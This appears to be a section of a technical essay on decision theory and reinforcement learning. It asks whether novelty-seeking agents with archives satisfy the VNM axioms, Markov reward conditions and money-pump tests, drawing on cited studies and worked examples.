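The argument requires the scoring rule to stay the same. Suppose the program plans on Monday to compose A and then B, because AB is worth 5 and AA is worth 3. On Tuesday the designer announces that repeats now earn 2.5 points. AA is now worth 5.5 and ranks above AB, so no single u on sequences of melodies fits both days. The argument still holds if the rule changes in a predetermined way. Creus Castanyer and colleagues observe that many exploration bonuses depend on neural networks whose weights change during training. If a fixed procedure updates the weights from the agent's experience, the trajectory still determines each score.

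Some versions of novelty search add randomly selected candidates to the archive, so the same outputs can lead to different archives and different scores. For u to remain a fixed function, the trajectory must record which candidates were added. The random selection is then part of the lottery.

### The history-discounted utility model

Economists have axiomatised a similar preference in people. Puig's *Taste for Variety* (2022) presents the history-discounted utility model, in which a consumer tires of a product by consuming it and recovers by consuming something else or nothing. In each period, the consumer receives a lottery over a finite set of products and a certain amount of money.

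Each product has an intrinsic utility, a satiation parameter λ and a recovery parameter β, both above 0 and at most 1. Consuming the product multiplies its current utility by λ. Each period without it divides its utility by β, up to the intrinsic level. In one of Puig's examples, a product has an intrinsic utility of 10 and both parameters are 0.8. Its utility is 8 after one use and 6.4 after a second. One period without it restores its utility to 8, and another to 10. The consumer adds up these utilities and the utility of the money over all periods, discounting later ones.

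Puig proves that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy ten axioms. The first requires a single ranking of whole consumption streams to be complete and transitive, and the second requires it to be continuous. Preferences after a particular history come from using this ranking to compare streams that share that history and continue with no consumption. The consumer can therefore consistently prefer product x to product y after one history and y to x after another, as the melody program does.

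The model's axioms include a more limited form of independence than the VNM theorem uses. It applies, for each possible history, to the lottery over products in the current period, but not to lotteries over entire streams. Two other axioms describe satiation and recovery, and the rest separate these effects from impatience. The model therefore supports the idea that a taste for variety is compatible with orderly preferences under risk, but it does not simply apply the VNM theorem to trajectories.

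Puig's model also covers only some novelty scores. Its satiation axiom implies that each use reduces a product's utility by the same proportion. A count bonus that falls from 1 to 0.71 and then to 0.58 passes the VNM check but violates this axiom, because it drops by 29% and then by 18%. Nearest-neighbour scores do not fit either, because in the model, consuming one product never makes a similar product less attractive.

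### Endless runs

Every trajectory so far has had a finite total, but an endless run may not. With the melody program's original scores, the total can never exceed 5, however long the run is. But a count bonus of 1/√N adds up without limit, even if the system produces A forever. After 100 outputs, producing only A has earned 18.6 points and alternating between A and B has earned 25.5. The alternating system's lead keeps growing, but over an endless run both totals are infinite, so u ranks the two runs equally.

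Infinite utilities also break independence. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) compares three coin flips that all yield infinite utility on heads. On tails, they yield nothing, 10,000 or −10,000. All three have infinite expected utility, so an agent that maximises it has no preference among them, even though it prefers 10,000 to nothing. Continuity fails too. If the best outcome has infinite utility and the other two are worth 5 and 2, a mixture of the best and worst is better than 5 if there is any chance of the best, and worth only 2 if there is none, so no probability makes the agent indifferent between the mixture and the middle outcome.

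The same trouble can arise when every run is finite. Suppose a run lasts 2ⁿ steps with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the system finds something new at every step, earning 1 point each time. Each possible length contributes 1 to the expected total, so the expectation is infinite. This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. A 50% chance of playing this gamble has the same infinite expected value as playing it for certain (*Evaluating the Infinite*, 2025). Many decision theorists have concluded that utilities must be bounded. *Evaluating the Infinite* instead explores hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. On this approach, the 50% chance is worth half as much, but continuity still fails.

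The simplest repair is to end every run after a fixed number of steps. Every total is then finite if no single score can be infinite, but behaviour may depend on when the run ends. In another of Puig's examples, three products have intrinsic utilities of 5, 4 and 3, and the consumer has nine periods. The best plan is to consume all three in turn, consume nothing for one period so that they recover, and then consume all three again. With only two periods left, another rest would no longer be worthwhile, so the consumer skips it.

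Discounting allows the run to continue forever, because if no score exceeds S and the discount factor is γ, the total is at most S/(1 − γ). For example, a count bonus with a maximum of 1 and γ = 0.9 totals at most 10. The discounted total is a valid utility function on endless trajectories, although it gives the distant future little weight and can make the order of outputs matter.

Bowling and colleagues compare endless runs without assigning them a total. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, for every n beyond some point, its first n steps are at least as good as the other's. This criterion, which can be called eventual dominance, correctly ranks alternating above always producing A under the count bonus, because alternating has the higher cumulative bonus from the second output onwards.

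However, eventual dominance can leave policies unranked. *A Taste for Variety* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer, 2024) studies a decision maker who tires of an action as its share of past choices grows. In the version with the strongest fatigue, the payoff from an action is its basic payoff multiplied by one minus that share. If action a has a basic payoff of 1 and action b has a basic payoff of 10, alternating between them at every step gives a long-run average of 2.75. If the decision maker instead alternates between blocks of a and b, each as long as everything before it, the average never settles. It falls to about 1.85 at the end of each long block of a and rises to about 3.23 at the end of each long block of b, so neither policy eventually dominates the other.

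The block run therefore overtakes simple alternation and falls behind it again infinitely often, so neither eventually dominates the other and completeness fails. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues consider evaluating such runs by the lowest or the highest level to which their averages keep returning. Alternation ranks above the block run under the first measure but below it under the second. Either measure gives every run a finite utility, which is enough to satisfy the axioms for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but the axioms do not determine which measure to use. Long-run averages are also useless for count bonuses, because the average bonus approaches zero whether a system always produces A or alternates.

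### Diversity within a run and across runs

Some objectives measure how diverse a policy's behaviour is across all its possible runs taken together, and they violate independence even when all runs are short and all scores are finite.

A common measure is entropy. If an output x makes up a share d(x) of the total, the entropy is

H(d) = −Σ d(x) · log₂ d(x),

where the sum runs over all outputs with a positive share. It is 0 bits if there is only one output and 1 bit if two outputs have equal shares. There are two ways to apply it to a policy that may produce different runs. One can calculate the entropy of each run and take the average, which gives E[H(d)]. Or one can first average the shares over all possible runs and then calculate the entropy, which gives H(E[d]). For runs of two days, the results are:

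| Policy | Average entropy within runs | Entropy of the overall distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin once, then always A or always B | 0 | 1 |
| Alternate A and B | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows the violation. Under the overall measure, "always A" and "always B" both have entropy 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. Independence requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with "always B". Mixing "always B" with itself leaves the entropy at 0, but mixing "always A" with "always B" gives the coin flip, which has entropy 1. The agent therefore strictly prefers a mixture of two equally ranked options to either option, which no expected-utility maximiser can do.

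Measuring entropy within each run avoids this, because entropy is then a fixed function of the trajectory and the agent maximises the expected value of that function. The coin flip is worth 0, as independence requires, because every run it produces is monotonous. To score well, the agent must vary its outputs within a single run, as it does by alternating. An archive that starts afresh with each run works in the same way, since it compares each output only with others from the same run.

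Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, found that most research on such objectives uses the overall measure, even though real agents complete only a limited number of runs. In one test, an agent had six steps to visit three states as evenly as possible. The policy that was best for individual runs took its past visits into account and visited each state equally often in every run. The policy that was best for the overall distribution chose randomly in all three states, and some of its runs were uneven.

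The two measures agree when the objective is linear in the shares, as an ordinary sum of fixed rewards is. They also get closer when several runs are scored as a group. If the program flips a new coin before each run, two pooled runs have an expected entropy of 0.5 bits, because they differ half the time. Four runs have 0.78 bits, and the value approaches 1 as the group grows. For any fixed group size, the objective is still the expected value of a function, but the outcome is now the whole group, so independence holds for lotteries over groups but not for lotteries over single runs.

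Making each run longer does not always remove the difference. Mutti and colleagues suggested that it fades in endless runs, but *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the number of runs still matters there. For example, if the coin flip commits the program to one melody forever, each run has an entropy of 0 however long it lasts. Santos, Sardinha and Melo prove in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) that when endless discounted runs are scored individually, the best policy sometimes has to take past steps into account.

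A related conflict with independence arises in reinforcement learning methods that reward an agent for choosing its actions randomly. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves it by distinguishing chance from choice. Pitis applies independence only to lotteries imposed by the environment, whose value should be the weighted average of the values of their results. When the agent itself chooses, having several good options may be worth something extra. Pitis shows that, with additional axioms about choice, this extra value equals the entropy of the agent's action probabilities multiplied by a constant.

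This solution does not work for the overall measure of diversity, because the entropy of the overall distribution is 1 bit whether the program flips the coin or the environment flips it and imposes the result. Independence therefore fails for lotteries of pure chance, the ones to which Pitis still applies it.

Constraints on averages can cause the same failure. Suppose a designer wants as much novelty as possible, provided that expected quality is not negative. Run X has novelty 5 and quality −1, run Y has novelty 3 and quality 0, and run Z has novelty 0 and quality 1. The designer prefers Y to X, because X violates the constraint. But if each is mixed half and half with Z, the mixture with X has expected quality 0, so it is allowed, and its expected novelty is 2.5. The mixture with Y has expected novelty of only 1.5, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give an example with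 this structure and show that such constraints can also violate continuity. If the designer instead subtracts a fixed penalty for poor quality within each run, every trajectory again gets a single number, and all four axioms hold.

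## Why the score is not a fixed reward for each output

The total novelty score gives every trajectory a fixed utility, which is enough to satisfy the four VNM axioms. Standard reinforcement learning usually makes a stronger assumption, that the reward is Markov, meaning each step earns a fixed number regardless of what came before it. If composing A earns 3 points on Monday, it earns 3 points every other day. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem one step at a time, so they fit many existing planning and learning algorithms. A novelty score is not a Markov reward if a step records only the output. Bowling and colleagues identified the exact condition it violates.

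### Temporal γ-indifference

Let t be a single step, which consists of an observation and an action, and let t·h be the history h with t placed before it. Each step has its own discount factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. For any lotteries L and M over histories, temporal γ-indifference requires that

[1/(1+γ(t))]·(t·L) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))]·M ~ [1/(1+γ(t))]·(t·M) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))]·L.

The condition is easiest to understand when γ(t) = 1. A coin toss then decides between two histories, one of which will begin with the extra step t. The agent must not care which history has the extra step, even if it strongly prefers one history to the other.

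If the preferences also satisfy the VNM axioms, both sides have expected utilities, and these must be equal. Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) and rearranging gives a simpler form:

u(t·h) − u(t·h′) = γ(t)[u(h) − u(h′)].

Placing the same step before two histories can therefore shrink the difference between them, but it cannot increase or reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward function r and discount function γ give it a utility function with

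u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the empty history has utility 0. To get from the axioms to the reward, let h′ be the empty history in the simpler form. This gives u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), so r(t) can be defined as u(t), the utility of a history that contains only t. In the other direction, subtracting the equation for t·h′ from the equation for t·h removes r(t) and leaves the simpler form of the axiom. Applying the equation repeatedly gives the usual discounted sum, r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on.

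### A counterexample with two outputs

Suppose a program can produce A or B, starts with an empty archive, and earns a first-visit bonus of 1 for each new output. The histories A and B are each worth 1. AA is also worth 1, because the repeat earns nothing, and AB is worth 2.

Let t = A, h = A and h′ = B. The left side of the equation is u(AA) − u(AB) = 1 − 2 = −1. The right side is γ(A)[u(A) − u(B)] = γ(A) × 0, which is 0 for every value of γ(A), so temporal γ-indifference fails. The four VNM axioms still hold because the program maximises the expected value of a fixed function of histories.

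Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that recovers the reward and discount from a set of preferences, assuming that all five axioms hold. When applied to this score, the algorithm sets γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, which for A is 1/1 − 1 = 0. A discount of 0 means that nothing after an initial A has any value, so AB should be worth 1, but its actual value is 2.

The axiom also fails when repetition lowers the score more gradually. With a count bonus of 1/√N, AA is worth 1.71 and AB is worth 2, so the left side is −0.29 and the right side is still 0. The axiom fails with the melody program's scores of 3 and 2 too, because the left side is 3 − 5 = −2 and the right side is γ(A) × (3 − 2), which cannot be negative. In general, the axiom fails whenever two outputs start out equally novel and producing one of them lowers its own score more than it lowers the other's.

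David Abel and colleagues described a very similar case in 2021, in work on the limits of Markov rewards. An agent chooses between two actions in a first state and again in a second state, and its behaviour is acceptable only if the two choices differ. This is effectively a novelty objective with an archive of one action. A fixed reward would have to favour the same action in the second state whichever action the agent chose in the first, so no Markov reward can make exactly the acceptable policies best. Bowling and colleagues show that the preference for differing choices violates temporal γ-indifference.

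The counterexample concerns how a goal can be written as a reward. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. On this view, a drop in A's score from 1 to 0 does not show that the goal has changed. Both scores can belong to the same ranking of histories, but a reward function that gives each output one fixed number cannot express that ranking.

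### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a condition that is easier to interpret. Suppose a trajectory τ ends in state s, and the lotteries L and M both start from s. Memorylessness requires that

τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

The agent can then ignore how it reached s when it compares possible futures. The melody program violates this condition if its state does not include the archive, because composing A reverses its preference between A and B. That reversal would be a contradiction only if we also assumed memorylessness.

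Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that the VNM axioms and memorylessness together are equivalent to a utility of the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where m(t) is a positive multiplier. This is almost the same as the formula of Bowling and colleagues, except that m(t) can be larger than 1, so a step can make everything after it matter more. The other difference is that γ(t) can be 0, in which case nothing after the step matters at all. Memorylessness rules this out if the agent prefers some futures to others.

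The benefit is a much shorter description of the agent's goal, with two numbers per step instead of one for every trajectory. If long-run values exist, there is also an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

A plain sum of rewards, with m(t) = 1 at every step, requires a stronger condition called additivity. Under additivity, changing the beginning of a trajectory changes the total by a fixed amount, so the agent can optimise the rest separately.

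### Putting the archive into the state

Without memorylessness, the utility function still yields a reward that depends on history, namely the utility that each step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

In the first-visit bonus example, A scores u(A) − 0 = 1 at the start, u(AA) − u(A) = 0 after A, and u(BA) − u(B) = 1 after B. But this formula needs a separate number for every combination of step and history.

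Novelty scores need much less information. If two histories leave the same archive, every possible next output scores the same after either of them. The archive can therefore replace the history. An augmented state consists of the environment's state and the archive, and for two outputs with a first-visit bonus it gives this table:

| Archive before the step | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
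| Empty | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

The table never changes. Producing A from an empty archive and producing A again are now different steps, with rewards of 1 and 0. The counterexample no longer works because it treated them as the same step. After A, the continuations are "A again", with a reward of 0, and "B for the first time", with a reward of 1. The left side of the equation is (1 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −1, and the right side is γ(0 − 1) = −γ, so they are equal when γ = 1.

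Whether an objective is memoryless depends on what the state contains. Haskell makes this dependence explicit by defining preferences relative to a chosen state system. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state when a goal isn't memoryless.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's strictest condition, path-obliviousness, makes any two trajectories with the same start and end equally good, so utility has the form φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is some function of the state. When the state includes the archive, a count bonus satisfies this condition because its total is the gain in a function of the archive. Nearest-neighbour distance then satisfies additivity but not path-obliviousness, because different orders can lead to the same archive with different totals.

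The archive must contain enough information for its next update. Creus Castanyer and colleagues state this requirement for their method, in which each update may use only the latest step. Visit counts meet it because each step adds 1 to one count and leaves the rest unchanged. A windowed archive that keeps the last three outputs must also record their order, because the oldest is removed next.

The table is a small example of a reward machine, which Malegaonkar and colleagues use to analyse rewards that depend on the past. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states and rules for moving between them and issuing rewards. Here the internal states are the four possible archives. If the machine's state and the current observation are together enough to predict the next observation and reward, adding that state to the agent's input makes the problem Markov.

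Such a reward can exist even if the agent can't see the archive. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals defined on the agent's observations from goals defined on its designer's observations. A designer who can see the archive may have preferences that satisfy all five axioms, while the agent receives rewards it cannot calculate from what it sees.

A larger state cannot repair every objective, but Bowling and colleagues say it does in one of their examples. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1, and tries to maximise its average total minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of the number it received, which requires memory. Bowling and colleagues attribute this difficulty to temporal γ-indifference.

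Remembering the first number lets the agent choose well, but this example also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is 3 times the variance. A coin toss between totals of 0 and 1 is worth 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, which is less than a guaranteed 0, even though the agent prefers 1 to 0. Extra memory cannot remove this violation or make the entropy of the overall distribution across runs satisfy independence.

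### The size of the augmented state

With a first-visit bonus, each of n possible outputs is either in the archive or not, so there are up to 2ⁿ archives. Ten outputs give 1,024 archives, and 100 give about 10³⁰. A robot's state must also include its position. In a building with ten rooms, the robot can be in any room it has visited, so the 10 original states, one per room, can become as many as 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120. Because of this exponential growth, Prajapat and colleagues reject the simple approach of including all past states in the current one.

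A count bonus needs even more states, since it depends on how often each output has occurred. After 100 outputs of ten kinds, there are about 4.3 trillion possible sets of counts, still far fewer than the 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories. A score based on distance to the single nearest neighbour requires only the set of different outputs so far.

Prajapat and colleagues show that an agent needs none of this information if the starting state is fixed and nothing is random. A policy that sees only the current state and the time can then do as well as any policy that uses the full history, although the best such policy may still be hard to find. "A on Monday, B on Tuesday" is a policy of this kind, because on Tuesday the archive can contain only A.

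This shortcut fails when chance determines some of the outputs. Suppose a coin toss determines Monday's output and the program chooses Tuesday's. If the program can read the archive, it always produces the other output and scores a total of 2. If its only input is the day, it repeats Monday's output half the time and scores 1.5 on average, whatever it chooses.

Designers can also try to make the state space smaller. Anand and colleagues do this for rewards with diminishing returns by pruning a graph that represents the reward function. Designers can also give a neural network the archive as a list of counts. The network needs one input per count, and similar archives can lead to similar decisions without a separate table entry for each.

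### Experiments with visible counts

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested this second approach in 2023 and called it Stationary Objectives for Exploration (SOFE). They expected neural networks to handle a larger set of states better than a changing reward. In their main comparison, all agents were trained with the same count bonuses, but only some received the counts as input.

The tests used three mazes on 32-by-32 grids and a large three-dimensional map, with six random seeds. Agents that saw the counts generally covered more of each environment. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, agents without a bonus never reached it during training. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, came close to the best possible performance only when they could see the counts. The same was true of PPO with a memory network, which could in principle have learned to keep its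 own counts.

In another test, the researchers altered the counts given to trained agents so that every location except one appeared to have been visited, and the agents headed for the remaining location. This is good evidence that the agents had learned to use the archive to decide where to go, and that the extra input did more than stabilise training.

Showing agents the archive also helped with the elliptical bonus, whose archive is a 512-by-512 matrix. Agents that did not see the matrix could solve a set of connected rooms but did not consistently reach the goal in mazes whose layout and appearance changed every episode. They reached it consistently when they were shown either the full matrix or only its diagonal.

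The results were more mixed in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time and chooses left or right. Only moving right at every step leads to the goal, for a total reward of 0.99. The rival method, DeRL, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit what the first one finds. Average returns over 100,000 evaluation episodes were:

| Grid size | DQN with SOFE | DQN with DeRL | A2C with SOFE | A2C with DeRL | PPO with SOFE | PPO with DeRL |
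|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that SOFE does better on the harder grids. This is true with DQN, a third standard algorithm. At size 30, SOFE scored 0.42 and DeRL scored 0.10, although the standard deviation of SOFE's score was 0.33. With A2C, DeRL did better at four of the five sizes, and SOFE led by only 0.01 at the other. With PPO, each method clearly won at some sizes. DeepSea is also a weaker test of whether seeing the archive helps than the maze experiments, which changed only the agent's input, because DeRL differs from SOFE in other ways too.

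### Agents that must remember what they have exhausted

An agent that cannot see the archive can try to reconstruct it from memory. How well this works may depend on the type of memory. In Malegaonkar and colleagues' invisible-path task, with no penalty for leaving the path, the E3B bonus raised the success rate from 17% to 63% for GatedDeltaNet, a recent memory network, but only from 14% to 17% for the older LSTM design. The agents also had to remember the path itself, so these figures do not separately measure how well each network kept track of past visits.

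In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called JAMEL specifically to remember what it had tried. JAMEL explores web applications, such as shopping and travel sites, by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. A step earns 1 point if it makes the application run code that has not yet run in that session, and 0 otherwise. The record of executed code remains when the browser returns to the start page, so the agent cannot earn the same points again by starting over.

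JAMEL sees the page but not the record of which code has run, so it must infer from its own history which actions can no longer produce anything new. Even if it remembered every page and click perfectly, it could not know exactly what had run. The researchers have the augmented state that would make this reward Markov, but the agent can only estimate it.

For each past step, a language model with 2 billion parameters compresses what the agent saw and did into a vector of 2,048 numbers. A second model, with 7 billion parameters, receives all these vectors with the current page and chooses the next action. The memory grows by one vector per step, whether or not that step uncovered anything.

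The researchers used the novelty score to select JAMEL's training examples. Another language model first explored 86 applications with its full history available. The researchers then cut each episode after its last rewarded step and discarded episodes that had no rewarded steps. JAMEL learned to imitate the actions in the remaining 24,000 examples, whereas agents in the SOFE experiments learned by maximising the bonus directly.

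In tests on ten new applications with 50 steps each, JAMEL averaged 20.7 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 19.9 when given its full history as text, including past rewards, and 20.9 when also given a screenshot of the current page. Two open models with 8 billion parameters, which shortened or summarised their histories, scored 8.4 and 5.9. JAMEL used about 2,100 input tokens (word fragments) per step, while the two Gemini agents used about 38,000 and 47,000.

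Tian and colleagues suggest that the open models stopped making progress because they discarded important parts of their history. That is plausible, but JAMEL had also trained on thousands of successful explorations of similar applications, and the study did not include an identically trained agent without memory. The near tie with Gemini is better evidence about the memory itself, since it shows that an agent with compressed vectors can explore about as well as one that rereads everything. JAMEL still got stuck in some applications, such as the shopping site Pinduoduo, where it repeatedly tried to use buttons blocked by a pop-up window.

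## Whether a novelty seeker can be money-pumped

Once the melody program has composed A, it prefers B to A. A trader might try to profit from such reversals by selling the program one output after another until the program is back where it started, with less money. Cyclic preferences allow this, but a ranking that changes with the archive is not necessarily cyclic.

### The standard pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example from 1955. A dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. Starting with A, the candidate pays $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract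 and $60 less.

A souring of A is an option that is just like A except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. The candidate ends up with A and less money, which is a souring of A, written A⁻.

Such trades count against the agent's preferences only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, its preferences stay constant throughout, and the final outcomes include everything it cares about. The first condition is needed because losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. Under these conditions, an agent that knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free violates what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability.

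An agent that knows the offers can also plan, which defeats the standard pump. Backward induction starts with the last choice and works back. At the last offer, the candidate would swap B for A⁻, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A⁻. The candidate would rather keep C, so it makes only the first swap.

Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump avoids this by asking for the payment first. The agent holds A and receives up to three offers in order: pay a small sum to keep A (A⁻), swap A for B, and swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. At the third offer, the agent would take C. At the second, it therefore compares B with C and would take B. At the first, it compares A⁻ with B and takes A⁻. It has paid to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

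### A permanent archive

Now suppose that a novelty seeker holds A, which is already in its archive. It scores 1 when it acquires an item for the first time and 0 for a repeat, and each swap costs 0.2. A trader offers the same kind of circuit:

| Offer | Novelty score | Cost | Net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A for B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Accept |
| Swap B for C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Accept |
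| Swap C for A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Refuse |

The agent has spent 0.4 and received 2 units of novelty in return, and it would make the same choices if it knew all three offers in advance. The upfront version also fails, because the agent would not pay to end the trading when it could gain 0.8 by waiting for B.

The trader could still make the result look like a money pump by returning A for free. The agent would have no reason to refuse, and would end up with its original item and 0.4 less money. But the trader cannot repeat this, because the agent has no further use for B or C.

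The result also holds for any finite series of offers if the agent assigns every trajectory a fixed number that accounts for trading costs and correctly foresees how its outputs will change the archive. Backward induction then leads it to a plan with the highest expected total. Refusing every offer is one of the available plans, so the agent never chooses a souring of what it would get by refusing.

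The trades are not a valid money pump whether outcomes are single items or trajectories. If outcomes are single items, the trades violate two of Gustafsson's conditions, because the agent's ranking changes along the way and the description of each outcome omits whether the agent has had the item before. If outcomes are trajectories, the trades meet both conditions, but the agent's preferences contain no cycle.

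### An archive that forgets

Suppose instead that the archive keeps only the last two outputs. The agent starts with A, buys B and then buys C. C pushes A out of the archive, so A scores 1 again. The agent then buys A, which pushes out B, so B scores 1 again, and the agent keeps swapping forever.

Each circuit of three swaps costs 0.6 and earns 3 units of novelty, a net gain of 2.4. But suppose the agent's designer wants as many distinct items as possible and pays the same costs. The first circuit adds B and C, and every later circuit loses 0.6.

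| Circuits completed | Total cost | Net gain by the agent's score | Net gain by distinct items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 24.0 | −4.0 |

A larger window does not necessarily prevent money-pumping. If the archive keeps w items, a circuit of w + 1 items is enough, because each item leaves the archive just before the agent is offered it again. The trader can also charge more, since the agent will accept any price below 1 per swap. There is no limit to the total the trader can collect, whereas a permanent archive with two unfamiliar items would keep it below 2.

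Whether this is a money pump depends on what counts as an outcome. After the first circuit, the agent holds A and its archive contains C and A. After the second, it has the same item and archive but 0.6 less money. If an outcome consists of the item, the archive and the money, the second situation is a souring of the first, and the trader has pumped the agent, which could have avoided the loss by refusing to trade. If an outcome is a whole trajectory, the second situation also includes three more outputs that scored as novel. It is then not a souring, because a souring has to be the same in every other respect, and the agent has made three purchases that were worth the price.

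Whether these trades count as a money pump therefore depends on which set of outcomes is used. The agent loses nothing by its own score. The designer loses, having wanted distinct items but built an agent that prefers something else. This is a good reason not to use a windowed score to collect distinct items, but it doesn't make the agent's preferences incoherent.

Never ceasing to trade doesn't show that the agent is incoherent either. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers in which each trade brings the agent more money, but an agent that accepts every trade must return all of it and pay extra. Anyone who prefers more money to less faces this problem, so it can't show that a particular preference is irrational. Gustafsson answers that foresight prevents the loss. If rationality required the agent to accept every trade, the first trade would amount to choosing A⁻ over A, and the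 agent would refuse it.

Some recent systems show a language model only part of their past work. *MedDCR* (2025) describes a system that designs workflows for medical coding. It records every workflow it has tried, but shows the model that proposes new ones only the highest-scoring workflows and, to prevent repetition, the most recent ones. *MOSAIC* (2026), which concerns computer processor design, limits the memory to 32 rows and prompts the model for a candidate structurally different from those already tried. *AgentDiscover* (2026) instead keeps every idea and candidate in a database that the agent can search. In the first two systems, the memory guides the model's proposals and does not set a reward, but a design that has dropped out of view could look new again.

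### Histories and tickets

A post on the forum LessWrong, *a confusion about preference orderings*, raises a similar problem for cycles in general. If the states A, B and C include everything that matters to an agent, an agent that has gone round the loop 10,000 times and returned to A is as well off as when it started. The loop harms the agent only if it loses something on each circuit, such as money. But then money is part of the state, and the agent never returns to A. The post adds that an agent able to plan would foresee the loss and avoid it. This is a good reply to the standard pump but not to the upfront version, which works on agents that plan.

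In the comments, one reader suggested that preferences should concern whole histories. On this view, an agent that pays for every circuit and is content with the result just likes an unusual history. The author objected that famous arguments about sequences of choices would then make no sense, and that very little would be irrational, because even preferences that seemed to change completely from moment to moment would be acceptable.

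The reader replied with an example. Someone who likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays may pay $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. The person gets the right shirt for the day each time, so this is not a money pump. But suppose that, for next Monday alone, the same person prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. The person exchanges a ticket for a red shirt on Monday for a yellow ticket, exchanges that for a green one, and then pays $1 to get the red ticket back. This leaves the person worse off by their own standards, even though their preferences concern histories. The argument assumes only that the trades themselves don't affect what the person prefers.

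Swapping items violates this assumption for a novelty seeker, because each swap changes the archive. The assumption holds if the agent instead trades tickets for its next output and produces nothing until the trading ends. With A in the archive, tickets for B and C are worth 1 each and a ticket for A is worth 0. The agent would pay to exchange A for B, but not B for C or C for A. No circuit of tickets can pump it, because each ticket has a fixed numerical value and the agent's preferences among them therefore cannot form a cycle. The same is true with a windowed archive, which forgets an old item only when a new one enters.

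However, a trader could use tickets to money-pump a system that always followed novelty judgments that are cyclic while the archive stays fixed. For example, a language model that compared outputs in pairs might judge A more novel than B, B more novel than C, and C more novel than A.

Another commenter on the post distinguished having cyclic preferences from wanting to travel in a cycle. Someone with cyclic preferences who has to choose one of A, B and C cannot settle on an answer. A traveller who wants to go endlessly from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back may be wasteful, but is not being illogical. The windowed agent is like the traveller, since it always has a definite preference about which item to get next.

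### Whether finer outcomes dissolve every pump

This defence of the novelty seeker depends on describing its outcomes in more detail, and the same method might seem to excuse any agent. An agent with cyclic preferences could claim to be avoiding the outcome "A⁻ when I could have kept A", which is worse than ordinary A⁻. If every difference in description could create a new outcome, no series of choices would count as irrational.

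Gustafsson's answer is the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which counts two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between getting one or the other for certain. John Broome's rival principle distinguishes two outcomes if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. The principles disagree about outcomes so different that rationality requires a preferential gap between them. Broome's principle treats these as the same, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

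To apply the principle, we must judge what it is rational to care about. Gustafsson argues that once A is gone, the chance to have kept it is a sunk cost, and that caring about a sunk cost for its own sake is irrational. "A⁻ when I could have kept A" is therefore the same outcome as A⁻. *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges that such restrictions go beyond a purely formal decision theory.

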